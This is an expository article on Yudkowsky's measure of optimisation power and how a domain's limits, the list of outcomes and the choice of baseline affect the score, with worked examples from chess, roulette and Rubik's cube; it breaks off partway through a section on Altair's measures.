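# Optimisation power and the limits a domain sets on what an agent can achieve

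## What optimisation power is, and why the domain matters

Optimisation power measures how far an agent has moved the world up its own ranking of outcomes. The less often a result at least as good would have occurred with nobody steering, the higher the score, which is usually given in bits. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence and rationality, proposed the measure in two blog posts in September and October 2008. It belongs to agent foundations, the field that tries to define agents and goals mathematically. Much of the discussion has taken place in posts and comments on the web forum LessWrong.

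Agents here include people, chess programs and natural selection, which favours whatever replicates better. LessWrong's reference page *Optimization* (2026) separates optimisers from other processes by what helps an observer to predict them. Someone playing the chess champion Magnus Carlsen cannot foresee his next move but can foresee that he will win. By contrast, an observer best predicts where a ball rolling down a complicated mountain will stop by following it from slope to slope until it sticks in some pit. Assuming that the ball is trying to reach the bottom leads to the wrong prediction.

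### The definition

The *domain* is the setting in which the agent acts: its possible states, its rules, its chance events, the other players, and what the agent can observe. An *outcome* is one way things can end up, described only in terms of what is being measured. For a chess game, the full description may be "White wins". The *outcome space* is the set of all possible outcomes. A *preference ordering* ranks the outcomes from worst to best without specifying how much better one is than another. The *baseline* gives the probability each outcome would have had if the agent had not optimised.

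Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, gives a short recipe. Take the outcome that the agent achieved. Count every outcome that ranks at least as high in the agent's preference ordering, the achieved one included, and divide by the size of the outcome space. The result is the size of the target that the agent hit, as a share of everything it could have hit. Then take the logarithm to base two of the reciprocal. If some outcomes are likelier than others, probabilities replace the counting, and *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) states the measure in that general form, with the name "default distribution" for the baseline:

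OP(x) = −log₂ P(an outcome at least as good as x, under the baseline)

Each additional bit therefore halves the target. The baseline would match or beat an outcome worth n bits once in 2ⁿ tries on average. Yudkowsky's earlier post *Optimization* (2008) puts 20 bits at about one in a million.

The mathematician Stuart Armstrong illustrates the arithmetic with eight possible outcomes, X0 to X7. All are equally likely under the baseline, and the agent prefers higher numbers.

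| Outcome achieved | Outcomes at least as good | Baseline probability | Optimisation power (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| X7 | 1 | 1/8 | 3 |
| X6 | 2 | 1/4 | 2 |
| X5 | 3 | 3/8 | 1.42 |
| X4 | 4 | 1/2 | 1 |
| X3 | 5 | 5/8 | 0.68 |
| X2 | 6 | 3/4 | 0.42 |
| X1 | 7 | 7/8 | 0.19 |
| X0 | 8 | 1 | 0 |

The logarithm is used partly because the raw numbers can be very large. Someone shuffling the letters of a book at random would need far more than a trillion attempts to get a play as good as Shakespeare's. The logarithm also lets us add scores from independent processes. If an agent hits a quarter of the space in one process (2 bits) and an eighth of the space in another (3 bits), it has hit 1/32 of the combined space, which is 5 bits.

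The worst outcome in the table gets 0 bits, the lowest possible score, so an agent that reliably steers itself there gets the same score as one that landed there by accident. Drawing one of the eight outcomes at random gives about 1.09 bits on average. A single result of one or two bits is therefore no reason to think that anyone was steering.

Yudkowsky reads the score as how surprised an observer would be by the result if they assumed no optimiser was around, and concludes that highly optimised events are strong evidence for an optimiser. A commenter under *Measuring Optimization Power* thought this repeated the fallacy behind p-values, which give the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if only chance is at work. The evidence depends on how probable the actual result is with an optimiser, compared with how probable it is without one. Suppose any optimiser in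 the domain would manage at least 100 bits. Then a 10-bit result is evidence against an optimiser, although chance would do as well only once in 1,024 tries. The commenter is right about inference. The score still describes how high a result ranks in the ordering, but inferring an agent from it requires some idea of what agents in that domain usually achieve.

A preference ordering chosen after the fact can also make a random outcome look optimised. If someone flips a coin 30 times and then declares that the resulting sequence was exactly what somebody wanted, the score is 30 bits even though no optimisation took place. Yudkowsky's answer is that a claim about what a mind wants, and how powerful it is, is justified only if it makes the description of future observations shorter than it would be without the claim. A simpler, practical rule for measurement is to fix the ordering before looking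 at the result.

Because the definition uses only a ranking of outcomes, it doesn't measure how much is at stake. Yudkowsky imagines a single switch that determines whether the world is saved or destroyed, and nobody knows which way it is set. If both settings are equally likely, forcing the switch into the right position counts as one bit of optimisation, the same as making a fair coin land heads.

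### The domain's share in the result

Everything so far treats the outcome space as if an able enough agent could reach any part of it. A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* (unnamed in the surviving copies of the thread) pointed out that this ignores the limits set by the domain. Fair roulette is at one end of a spectrum, because intelligence cannot influence the result at all. Skill helps a little in blackjack and a great deal in chess and Go, which are at the other end. The commenter asked how the calculation changes once we accept that "the domain may make some desirable situations impossible".

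The formula includes only the achieved outcome and the baseline, not which outcomes the agent could have reached. In the example above, the 1 bit that an agent gets with X4 may be all that the domain allows or a third of it.

To judge a disappointing score one has to know why the better outcome did not come about, and there are four quite different reasons.

An outcome may be impossible however capable the agent is. White, for example, cannot give checkmate on the first move of a chess game. An *infeasible outcome* is one that no course of action leads to, even if it is on the list and the agent prefers it to every other outcome. Opponents can make an outcome infeasible just as rules can, if they have a reply to everything the agent might try.

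Chance may decide whether an agent gets what it wants. Red comes up often at roulette, but a gambler who wants it can do nothing to make it more or less likely.

The agent may lack the information it needs to identify the best action. A blackjack player has to choose whether to take another card while one of the dealer's cards lies face down. In some hands one choice wins and the other loses, and a player who could see the face-down card would know which. Without seeing it, the player can't identify the winning choice, even though that choice is available.

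An agent may also fail because it doesn't find a way to reach its goal, even though one exists. In chess, both players see the whole board and know all the rules, so a player who overlooks a winning move had the move available and every fact needed to find it.

A better player with the same actions and the same view of the table would have done better only if the loss came from a poor decision. If the player lacked information, better observation would have helped. If the cause was bad luck, or winning was impossible, only a change to the domain, or to what the player can do in it, would have helped. The score doesn't show which of these caused a loss. A lost hand of blackjack can also have several of these causes at once, such as an unlucky card and a poor decision, so a single result seldom settles how good a player is.

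The boundaries between the four depend on how one describes the domain. If the gambler may time the ball and the wheel before placing a bet, some of what looked like chance becomes missing information. If the gambler has the timings but doesn't know how to calculate with them, the same shortfall becomes a failure to find the way. "Roulette" is therefore too loose a description for a measurement. The description also has to include what the player may observe and when the betting closes.

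### Why the score measures neither intelligence nor effort

Yudkowsky ends *Measuring Optimization Power* with a definition of intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization". Optimisation power supplies only the noun.

"Efficient" brings in resources, and *Optimization* suggests measuring a system's intelligence by dividing its optimisation power by the resources it used. By that standard it calls evolution stupid, because evolution needed a planet full of species and an immense stretch of time to produce butterflies. Human engineers cannot yet build a butterfly, but they are catching up with far less. A commenter there pointed out that if nobody counts the evaluations, the time or the resources, the best algorithm is usually an exhaustive search. This follows directly from the definition of optimisation power, since a program that tries all eight outcomes and keeps X7 scores 3 bits,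 the same as one that goes straight to X7. The commenter's point is an objection only if the score is meant to measure intelligence.

"Cross-domain" means succeeding in many settings. A program can reach the top of the scale at chess and be useless everywhere else, and Yudkowsky told a commenter in October 2008 that he did not equate intelligence with a number of bits in some arbitrary domain. The commenter had asked what distinguishes intelligence, on this account, from wealth and power, which also let people achieve unlikely goals. The raw score does not distinguish them. Armstrong gives the example of an idiot king, who has more optimisation power than a brilliant peasant because he can order an army to move, while the peasant may see exactly what ought to happen and be unable to bring it about. Armstrong did not count this against the measure, since he wanted to know how powerful a system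 is in its actual position, not how powerful it might be in another. That seems right for many purposes, such as predicting what a ruler, a firm or a machine is likely to bring about, since its resources affect the outcome. To compare how well the king and the peasant think, one would first have to put them in the same position.

A task's score can also differ from the effort it takes. One participant in the 2008 discussion compared two tasks, each with an output of ten million binary digits. In the first, no two neighbouring digits may differ. Only two strings qualify, all ones and all zeros, so success scores 9,999,999 bits, though a few lines of code can achieve it. The second task is to produce digits that play as a pleasant song when read as an MP3 file. Vastly more strings qualify, so success scores fewer bits, yet the work is much harder. Yudkowsky replied that the first task looks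 easy because a human sees the pattern at once. A searcher that could only try random strings and learn whether each one passed would find the first task harder, and the score reflects the difficulty for that searcher. He considers how impressive a solution looks to people a more complicated notion that has to be built on top of optimisation power.

Conversely, a powerful machine can have a low score. A machine whose only goal is that a certain coin should not come up heads could vaporise the coin and then harness a star's output to keep checking that it was gone. It would still score no more than about one bit, because chance alone would have met the goal half the time.

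Measured optimisation power also depends on what counts as one achievement. Yudkowsky's example is Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer. Its programmers did their work once, when they built it, but the machine had to search for its moves afresh in every game. If the machine is scored game by game, its total in bits grows with each win, whereas a person judging the programmers would be inclined to credit them only once.

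### The steps of a measurement

A measurement that allows for the domain has to settle several things, and the order matters because each choice constrains the later ones.

1. Name the agent, describe the domain and write down the preference ordering, all before looking at the results.
2. List the outcomes, and decide what to do about those that cannot happen.
3. Choose the baseline. This is the step that leaves most room for argument, because "if the agent had not optimised" can mean several things.
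4. Decide how to score gambles and differences in value. An agent often controls only the odds, and then a ranking is too little to go on. One needs a *utility function*, which attaches numbers to the outcomes that also express how much better one is than another.
5. Find the *ceiling*, the best result that any agent with the same actions and observations could obtain, given the rules and the opponents.
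6. Where chance decides part of the result, use repeated trials to tell skill from luck.
7. Work out how much the agent's observations could add to its control, and how far ahead it could steer at all if the system soon becomes unpredictable.
8. Only then compare the agent with others, or its score in one domain with its score in another.

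## Listing the outcomes, including those that cannot happen

The 2008 commenter asked how the calculation changes if the domain makes some desirable outcomes impossible. When the score is a simple count, the solution is to remove the impossible outcomes from both the total number of outcomes and the number at least as good as the one achieved. For example, the agent that achieved X4 among eight outcomes scored 1 bit. If X5, X6 and X7 cannot happen, five outcomes remain and X4 is the best of them, so the score becomes log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits.

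The list matters this much because a ranking contains no quantities. *Order-theoretic optimization*, a web page that describes optimisation purely in terms of rankings, explains that for systems that change over time, a ranking of states is enough to tell whether a system is moving up, but not whether it is optimising more strongly than another system that is also moving up. Comparing strengths requires something more, such as probabilities or a utility function. In Yudkowsky's simple recipe, the quantity comes from counting outcomes, so the score depends on which outcomes are on the list.

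### Correcting the count

Assume for now that chance plays no part, so that any given outcome is either feasible or not. With n outcomes on the list, k of them at least as good as the result, the uncorrected score is log₂(n / k). Now suppose that i of those k outcomes are infeasible, and so are b of the worse ones. Striking them out leaves n − i − b outcomes, of which k − i are at least as good as the result. The corrected score is

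log₂((n − i − b) / (k − i))

The bottom number cannot fall to zero, because the result did happen and is therefore feasible.

An impossible outcome that is worse than the result makes the list longer without making the target bigger, so it raises the uncorrected score. An impossible outcome that is better than the result adds one to both counts. Because k is smaller than n, the extra one makes a larger proportional difference to k. The target then takes up more of the list, and the score falls. For a result of X6 among the eight outcomes, the numbers are:

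| Outcomes that cannot happen | Outcomes left | At least as good as X6 | Score (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 2 | 2 |
| X7 | 7 | 1 | 2.81 |
| X0 to X3 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| X7 and X0 to X3 | 3 | 1 | 1.58 |

The two errors cancel if the same proportion of each group is infeasible, that is, if i/k = b/(n − k). For example, an agent that gets X4 still scores 1 bit if X0 and X7 are both impossible, since three of the remaining six outcomes are at least as good. There is little reason to expect equal proportions in practice, because the outcomes people would most like are often impossible.

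Comparing optimisers only with each other solves part of the problem of the outcome space's size, though a commenter replying to Armstrong in 2012 thought it would solve all of it. When two agents are scored on the same list, the difference between their scores depends only on how many outcomes are at least as good as each result, and the total number of outcomes, n, cancels out. Impossible bad outcomes add the same number of bits to every score, but impossible good outcomes shrink the differences between scores. An agent that reaches X6 beats one that reaches X4 by 1 bit on the full list of eight and by 1.58 bits once X7 is removed, though their order stays the same.

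### Four meanings of "possible"

To apply the correction one has to decide what counts as impossible. There are four lists to choose from, and each contains the next.

1. Outcomes that someone can describe.
2. Outcomes that the rules of the domain, or the laws of physics, permit.
3. Outcomes that some sequence of permitted moves would reach from the starting state.
4. Outcomes that this agent can reach from there, given its own actions and observations and what the other players do. This is the *feasible set*.

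Rubik's cube is a convenient example because all four lists can be counted exactly. The centre of each face stays in place, leaving 48 stickers that move, eight in each of six colours. Someone who peeled off those stickers and put them back anywhere could make about 2.9 × 10³³ patterns. Most of them don't match any arrangement of the real pieces. Some would have two white stickers on the same corner piece.

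Taking the cube apart and reassembling it keeps the stickers on their pieces. The eight corner pieces can be arranged in 8! orders (8 × 7 × 6 and so on down to 1), and each can be rotated three ways in its place. The twelve edge pieces can be arranged in 12! orders, and each can be placed two ways. Multiplying these gives 8! × 3⁸ × 12! × 2¹², or about 5.2 × 10²⁰ positions.

Turning the faces reaches only a twelfth of them. Rokicki (2008), in *Twenty-Five Moves Suffice for Rubik's Cube*, derives the number from three restrictions:

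- Any rearrangement takes either an even or an odd number of swaps, and the corners must match the edges in this respect. That halves the number of positions.
- The twists of the corners must add up to a whole number of full turns, which leaves a third.
- The number of flipped edges must be even, which halves the number again.

These restrictions leave about 4.3 × 10¹⁹ positions. A cube can be solved if and only if it satisfies them, a theorem that *The first law of cubology for the Rubik's Revenge* (Bonzio, Loi and Peruzzi, 2016) credits to Bandelow. A cube reassembled at random has a one in twelve chance of being solvable by turning. A cube with a single twisted corner cannot be solved this way.

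An agent may have fewer moves than the puzzle allows. A machine might, for example, be able to turn the top and bottom faces of a Rubik's Cube freely but the other four only by half-turns. These moves connect a set of 19.5 billion positions, including the solved one, and Rokicki's method relies on this. A machine that starts in this set can reach every position in it but can never leave it.

If the solved cube is the only outcome anyone wants, its score is the logarithm of the length of the list:

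| List | Positions | Score for the solved cube (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Any arrangement of the 48 stickers | 2.9 × 10³³ | 111.2 |
| Any reassembly of the pieces | 5.2 × 10²⁰ | 68.8 |
| Any position reachable by turning | 4.3 × 10¹⁹ | 65.2 |
| Any position reachable by the restricted machine | 2.0 × 10¹⁰ | 34.2 |

A limit on the number of moves also shortens the list. There are eighteen different turns, so an agent allowed at most ten turns has about 3.8 trillion sequences to choose from. Even if every sequence led to a different position, they would reach fewer than one in eleven million of the positions on the third list. A limit of 25 turns excludes none of them, since Rokicki proved that 25 turns are enough to solve any position. Later work lowered that number to 20.

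The third list depends on the starting state. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) writes it as Reach(s), the set of states that some policy can reach from state s. A policy is a rule that specifies what an agent does in each situation it may observe. A cube with a twisted corner can still reach 4.3 × 10¹⁹ positions, but the solved state isn't among them. Since the positions it can reach are all equally unwanted, an expert scores 0 bits on that cube, the same as someone who never touches it, and only the list shows that nobody could have scored more.

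Other players account for much of the difference between the third list and the feasible set. In chess, checkmate on White's fourth move is reachable from the opening position if Black makes mistakes that allow it, but it isn't in White's feasible set because White can't force it.

The feasible set has to contain every outcome the agent could bring about by choosing differently, as well as the one it does bring about. A chess program without randomness makes the same moves each time it plays the same game. If the set contained only the outcome of those moves, it would have one entry, and a brilliant program and a hopeless one would both score 0.

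*Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995) sets the standard for a machine as the best behaviour that any program could produce on it, because working out the best action takes time on any real computer. A list of outcomes based on this standard leaves out results that only faster hardware could have found. The standard is fair to a programmer who had to use the machine provided, but too lenient for a buyer who wants to know what the whole system can do.

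The size of the feasible set is also informative on its own. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) defines a person's power as roughly the base-two logarithm of the number of goals the person can choose to reach, given their information, their thinking ability and the behaviour of others. The number is an "effective" one because a person may be able to reach a goal only with some probability. This measures how much a person could achieve, whereas optimisation power measures what an agent did achieve within its feasible set.

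### When nobody knows which outcomes are feasible

Most domains have no theorem like the one for the cube, but checking whether a step is allowed is often much easier than finding a good plan. Astorga, Seedat and van der Schaar (2026), in *Optimization-like Reasoning in LLMs over Expanding Search Spaces*, use this fact to generate planning tasks for language models, such as finding a short delivery route. Each task comes with one program that checks individual steps and another that scores finished plans. Adding customers multiplies the possible routes, but checking a route and measuring its length still take little computation.

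A check of this kind can replace a full count. The correction adds log₂(f/g) to the uncorrected score, where f is the feasible share of the whole list and g is the feasible share of the outcomes at least as good as the result. Drawing outcomes from the list at random and checking them gives an estimate of f. For the reassembled cube, f is 1/12. If the result is the solved state, reached by turning, g is 1 and the correction lowers the score by 3.58 bits.

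This needs a check that works on outcomes as well as on single steps. The share g is usually harder to estimate, because outcomes as good as the result may be so rare that random draws never find any. A range of possible scores is then more informative than a single figure. For example, if we know that X4, X5 and X6 can happen, but not whether X7 or any of X0 to X3 can, a result of X6 is worth between 1 and 2.81 bits.

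### Padding with outcomes that can happen

A list of outcomes can inflate the score even after the impossible ones are removed. Tim Tyler, who criticised the measure in several LessWrong discussions, compared finding the smallest prime between a million and a billion with finding the smallest prime between a million and a trillion. The answer to both problems is 1,000,003, and someone who searches upwards from a million does the same work both times. If every whole number in the range is listed as an outcome, the answer scores 29.9 bits in the first problem and 39.9 in the second.

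Armstrong accepted the point and described an agent that must print a whole number, zero or above, and prefers smaller numbers. It will print 0. If the printer is limited to ten digits, the list of outcomes has 10¹⁰ entries, so printing 0 scores 33.2 bits. With a limit of twenty digits, it scores 66.4 bits. The printer can print the longer numbers, so the correction does not remove them from the list.

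The effect can be enormous. In a comment on *Measuring Optimization Power*, Tyler considered compressing the human genome by finding a short program that reproduces it. He doubted that it matters whether the search covers programs under one gigabyte or under ten. The raw sequence already fits into less than a gigabyte, so the larger programs are of no interest. Yet including them adds about 72 billion bits to the score of the same solution.

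Tyler concluded that comparing a result with the size of the search space makes little sense. He preferred to measure the effort an agent needs on typical problems, because one can record it without knowing anything about the unsearched parts of the space. He is probably right if the aim is to choose between two algorithms.

Both of the printer's scores are correct for someone pressing digits at random, but they don't show that the agent with the longer printer is 33 bits more powerful. There is no reason to think a printer would produce random digits without an optimiser. The usual remedy is to weight each outcome by its probability under the baseline.

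*Preliminary Thoughts on Quantifying Optimisation* abandons the idea of a score that depends only on the optimiser. Measuring an optimiser's work requires first specifying the possible configurations, the events to which probabilities apply, the probabilities themselves and the objectives. A score in bits should always be reported with these specifications.

### Lists with no end

For someone looking for the shortest program that does a certain job, the list of outcomes includes, in principle, every possible program. That list is infinite, so simple counting no longer gives useful scores. In 2012 a commenter imagined an agent that has to name a whole number, prefers larger ones, and names a million. Only a million numbers are worse and infinitely many are at least as good, so the target is practically the whole list and the score is 0. Naming a trillion also scores 0, although the agent much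 prefers it. If we remove the digit limit from Armstrong's printer, printing 0 scores infinitely many bits, but so does printing a million, which the agent likes far less.

One solution is to cut off the list. This does no harm if everything beyond the cutoff is infeasible, as when a machine has no memory for longer programs. Otherwise the choice of cutoff determines the score, as the digit limit did.

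Another way to handle an infinite list of outcomes is to use a measure, a rule that assigns a size to each set of outcomes. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* explains that an infinite outcome space needs one, and the baseline probabilities can serve this purpose. They can't all be equal, because an equal share of an infinite list is zero. Suppose the number 0 has probability 1/2, the number 1 has probability 1/4, the number 2 has probability 1/8, and so on. An agent that wants small numbers and prints 0 scores 1 bit, while an agent that wants large numbers and prints a million scores a million bits. Both scores are finite, but they depend almost entirely on the choice of probabilities, so a score on an unbounded list is only meaningful to the extent that this choice is justified.

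### Matching worlds that contain the agent with worlds that do not

Cube positions can be described without mentioning who turned the cube. Armstrong noticed a difficulty when the outcomes are complete states of the world, because a complete description includes whether the agent exists. In his example, eight outcomes are equally likely without the agent, and the agent makes X6 happen. None of those eight worlds contains the agent, but the resulting world does. To measure the result against them, we have to treat "X0 without the agent" and "X0 with the agent" as the same outcome. The agent would never allow X0, however, so "X0 with the agent" is an impossible world.

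He suggested coarse-graining, which means grouping worlds that are alike in the relevant respects and counting each group as one outcome. He had explored the idea in an earlier post, *The mathematics of reduced impact*, while looking for a way to penalise an AI for changing the world too much. There he proposed taking a huge number of measurements, such as the GDP of every country, the volume of sewage pumped through every city and the ticket prices of travelling circuses, and grouping worlds with very similar readings. *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2017) continued the search for a general definition of impact.

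Armstrong acknowledged that groups may combine worlds that people would find very different, or separate worlds that people would regard as virtually the same. Either mistake changes a simple count. If someone divides X7 into a hundred versions that differ only in the weather, the list has 107 entries, of which 101 are at least as good as X6, so an agent that achieves X6 scores 0.08 bits. If they divide X0 into a hundred versions instead, achieving X6 scores 5.74 bits.

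Duplicates have the same effect. Rokicki points out that infinitely many sequences of turns lead to each cube position, so a list of sequences would count each position many times. Language models can also propose the same move in different words, and Astorga and colleagues merge such answers before searching further.

Outcomes have to be grouped because tiny differences spread. Armstrong remarks that if the plant in his garden had been of another species, the atoms in the sun would be in different positions within about eight minutes. One commenter on his post objected that this defeats coarse-graining too, since a sneeze can end up preventing a hurricane. Another answered that the sneeze hardly changes the *probability* of any particular event one might ask about. That answer seems sufficient for measuring optimisation power, because the baseline only has to give probabilities for the groups,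 not identify the exact world that would have followed.

A small artificial world avoids the difficulty. One commenter on *The mathematics of reduced impact* suggested Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to a fixed rule about their neighbours. A program controls a region of 5 by 5 cells, and the experimenter runs the game with and without the program. The same cells describe both runs, so the experimenter can compare the runs directly.

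In this setting, including impossible outcomes can make the list far longer. A board of 100 by 100 cells has 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ patterns, so the program's most preferred pattern would score 10,000 bits if all of them were listed. But if the program sets its 25 cells once, at the start, those cells have only 2²⁵ possible settings. The feasible set therefore has at most 2²⁵ patterns, and no result can score more than 25 bits on it.

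For most real tasks, it is best to describe outcomes without mentioning the agent, as "White wins" does. This is impossible when the agent's own survival is part of what it wants. In a baseline world without the agent, its survival has probability zero and an infinite score, so the baseline must be a world where the agent exists but does not optimise.

### Choosing a list and recognising a padded one

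The feasible set is the right list for judging how well an agent chose among its options. Comparing the power of agents with different abilities in the same situation requires the third list, because it is the same for every agent. Armstrong's idiot king and brilliant peasant show the difference. Suppose 1,024 outcomes are reachable from their situation. The king can bring about any of them and gets the 256th best. The peasant can bring about only eight and gets the best of those, which ranks 512th overall. On the shared list, the king scores 2 bits and the peasant scores 1. On their own lists, the king still scores 2 bits out of a possible 10, while the peasant scores all 3 of a possible 3.

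The second list suits cases where someone may also change the starting state. For example, a person allowed to take the cube apart should be scored against the possible ways to reassemble it. The first list is a stopgap for when nobody knows what the rules permit, and its scores can be too high or too low.

A commenter under *How to measure optimisation power* came across an extreme case of padding. They suggested finding out what an agent wants by scoring it against every possible goal and picking the one with the highest score, but then noticed that every agent would appear to want the laws of physics to hold, and to achieve this goal perfectly. This happens only if the list of outcomes includes worlds in which those laws are broken. If the list contains only physically possible outcomes, they all satisfy this goal, so it is worth 0 bits.

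A high score when only one outcome was possible therefore suggests that the list includes outcomes that cannot happen. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) discusses a stone that is supposed to want cheese but cannot move, so acting at random and acting optimally have the same result. If we say instead that the stone wants to stay where it is, and list 1,024 locations as possible outcomes, it scores 10 bits. Only its current location is feasible, so the score is 0 bits if we count only feasible outcomes.

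This suggests testing the list by replacing the agent's choices with random ones and computing the score again. If all the listed outcomes are equally likely, random draws average less than 1.44 bits however long the list is. An average of 20 bits from random choices suggests that the list is full of bad outcomes that never happen, though it doesn't prove it, because some domains lead to good outcomes whatever anyone does, as a slope leads a ball downhill.

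When the outcomes at the top of the list are impossible, the strongest agents all stop at the same score, somewhere below log₂ n. But agents could also stop at the same score because they share a weakness, so establishing whether a better outcome was feasible requires an argument from the domain's rules.

Possible but irrelevant outcomes are the easiest kind of padding to detect. The test is to change a limit that the agent never comes near, such as the number of digits on Armstrong's printer, and recompute the score. If the score changes but the agent's behaviour does not, the difference in score comes from the list of outcomes.

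## Choosing the baseline

Weighting each outcome by its baseline probability automatically removes impossible outcomes, because an outcome with probability zero adds nothing to the target or to the total. If the baseline makes all the other outcomes equally likely, the score is the same as in the corrected count.

However, the baseline excludes outcomes that would never happen without the agent's optimisation, which are not quite the same as outcomes the agent cannot bring about. Suppose a robot is too noisy to tidy a room without waking the baby, and its owner would most like a tidy room and a sleeping baby. If the robot stayed off, a quiet visitor might tidy up, so the owner's preferred outcome has some baseline probability. That outcome therefore limits the robot's score, although the robot could never have achieved it.

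The agent may also achieve an outcome that never happens without it. If nothing better happens without it either, the target has probability zero and the score is infinite. If something better sometimes happens without the agent, the score is finite. For example, if X6 never happens without the agent but the better outcome X7 happens one time in eight, X6 scores 3 bits.

### Dealing with infinite scores

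When outcomes vary continuously, every exact outcome may have probability zero, but most scores remain finite. Suppose a number is drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1, and larger is better. The chance of drawing exactly 0.75 is zero, but a quarter of all draws are at least that large, so 0.75 scores 2 bits. Only a draw of exactly 1 gets an infinite score. Alex Altair, who works on agent foundations, defends the infinite score in the comments under *Draft: Introduction to optimization* (Altair, 2023), because hitting the exact endpoint would, he argues, be infinitely surprising.

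Infinite scores are less acceptable in a practical comparison, because two agents that both achieve things the baseline never produces get the same score, even if one did far better than the other. One remedy is to give the target a small positive probability. A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* does this for a tidying robot by supposing a 1 in 2,048 chance that the room would end up tidy without the robot, so tidying it scores 11 bits. A chance of one in a million would give about 20 bits, and few people could say which probability is closer to the truth.

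If a baseline probability of zero is estimated from trials, it is better to report a lower bound on optimisation power. Suppose 1,000 baseline runs produce nothing as good as the agent's result. At the usual 95% confidence level, the true probability could still be as high as 0.003, so the result represents at least 8.4 bits of optimisation.

### Five candidate baselines

The choice of baseline can matter more than anything the agent does. Suppose the eight outcomes are degrees of tidiness and a robot leaves a room at X6. The probabilities below are invented, except for the last, which is the commenter's figure.

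| Baseline | Chance of X6 or better | Score (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform count: all eight outcomes are equally likely | 1/4 | 2 |
| Random actions: the robot's motors run at random | 1/64 | 6 |
| Fixed reference agent: a hired cleaner does the job | 0.9 | 0.15 |
| No action: the robot stays off and nobody else tidies | 0 | Infinite |
| Observer's beliefs about the room without the robot | 1/2,048 | 11 |

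Altair suggests a *uniform count* for someone who knows nothing about the domain. For someone who knows a little, he suggests the maximum entropy distribution, which is as spread out as that knowledge allows. But real outcomes need not be distributed this way, as Armstrong's printer showed. The score also depends on how outcomes are grouped. One of Altair's examples is three coin flips, where more heads are better. There are eight sequences, so three heads score 3 bits. Someone who lists only the number of heads has four outcomes, and treating those as equally likely would give 2 bits. We know 3 bits is right because fair coins produce three heads one time in eight, but most domains have no such check.

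A baseline of *no action* comes closest to the everyday idea of making a difference, and one can often test what happens when the agent does nothing. But doing nothing isn't always neutral. A driver who lets go of the wheel soon crashes, so even mediocre driving scores well. A doctor who rightly decides not to operate gets the same score as one who never looked at the patient, however much skill the decision took.

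This baseline also doesn't specify which other agents to remove. A summary on the LessWrong wiki describes the measure as the improbability of the goals being met if "that process were not present", which removes one agent. Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* removes all optimisers. If the robot's owner would have tidied the room nine times out of ten, removing only the robot gives 0.15 bits. This is a fair measure of the difference the robot made, but a poor measure of how well it tidies. Removing the owner as well gives a higher score, but the robot then gets credit for tidying that would usually have happened without it.

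*Random actions* keep the agent's body, starting position and surroundings, and replace only its choices. A king who gives random orders still moves armies, so the real king gets no credit under this baseline for merely having an army. The baseline also prevents infinite scores in any domain with finitely many actions and steps, provided every sequence of actions has a nonzero probability, because every outcome the agent can bring about then has one too. Outcomes that no available sequence leads to have zero probability and are excluded.

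A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* illustrates the benefit of basing the baseline on the agent's available actions. An agent faces two buttons, one of which produces the best possible world and the other a taco. If the baseline is all possible worlds, pressing the first button takes vastly more optimisation power, though both are equally easy to press. If the baseline is a random press, the best world scores 1 bit and the taco scores 0.

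The problem with using random actions as the baseline is that the score depends on what we choose to count as one action. Suppose a driver passes ten junctions, can go left, right or straight on at each, and reaches the airport by only one combination of turns. Arriving scores 15.8 bits against random turns, but only 2 bits against a random choice between four routes marked on a map, one of which leads to the airport. Similarly, a robot that picks its movements at random is a far weaker baseline than one that picks at random between "put away a book" and "pick up a sock".

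Using a *fixed reference agent* as the baseline can show whether someone did better than a typical person would have, which is often what people want to know. Yudkowsky thinks people judge problems this way without noticing. They give little credit to a solution that is obvious to a human, though a chimpanzee or a snail might never find it. In 2008 he used this to explain why many people saw no progress in AI. The programs of the time did not even reach the solutions people found obvious.

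This baseline works best for agents about as good as the reference. Below that level, the scores bunch together near zero. If the cleaner matches or beats one robot 90% of the time and another 99%, the robots score 0.15 and 0.01 bits. An agent gets an infinite score if it does better than the reference ever could.

The baseline Yudkowsky had in mind is *an observer's beliefs*, on the assumption that no optimiser is present. This baseline is available even when nobody can run an experiment, and it can include whatever the observer knows. However, observers with different knowledge get different scores. Altair illustrates this with space probes that land on a cloudy planet and roll to the bottom of a crater. Someone who cannot see the surface would be surprised that they all end up in one place, but someone who knows about the crater would expect it.

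His other example is a rocket that brings samples from that planet back to Earth. We could assume the samples are equally likely to be anywhere in the space containing both planets. We could instead consider only the outcomes that release as much energy as the fuel contains, or only the orbits with that energy that pass through the launch site. Each added piece of knowledge makes the safe return less surprising. Altair concludes that there is "not always a clear, objective way to measure optimization".

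Random actions are usually the best starting baseline for judging how well an agent chose, provided that the measurement defines what counts as an action. Inaction is a better baseline for finding out what difference the agent made. In a game, either baseline must also specify how the opponent plays. Computing the score under a second baseline takes little work and shows how much the conclusion depends on the choice of baseline.

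### Altair's three measures

Altair distinguishes three quantities that people often confuse. In the formulas, P(≥x) is the total baseline probability of the states ranked at least as high as x.

*Absolute optimisation* is Yudkowsky's measure applied to a single state:

A(x) = −log₂ P(≥x)

The baseline is a probability distribution over states, chosen to reflect what the observer knows. A system can be in a high-scoring state without anyone having improved it, because it may have started there.

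*Relative optimisation* measures the change from a state x to a later state y:

R(y | x) = A(y) − A(x) = log₂(P(≥x) / P(≥y))

This measure uses the same distribution but sets zero at the starting state. An agent scores 0 if it stays where it started, above 0 if it moves up the ranking and below 0 if it moves down. With eight equally likely states, going from X3 to X6 scores 2 − 0.68 = 1.32 bits.

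Altair compares this to voltage, which only has meaning as a difference between two points. The comparison is only partly right, because the voltage between two points stays the same whichever point we call zero, but relative optimisation still depends on the baseline. Going from X4 to X6 counts as 1 bit if all eight states are equally likely. If the baseline chance of X4 or better is still 1/2 but that of X6 or better is 1/64, the same move counts as 5 bits.

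*Counterfactual optimisation*, from Altair's follow-up *Draft: The optimization toolbox* (2023), allows for systems that move up the ranking by themselves. Write xₜ for the state that x has turned into after time t, and take a set S of starting states for comparison:

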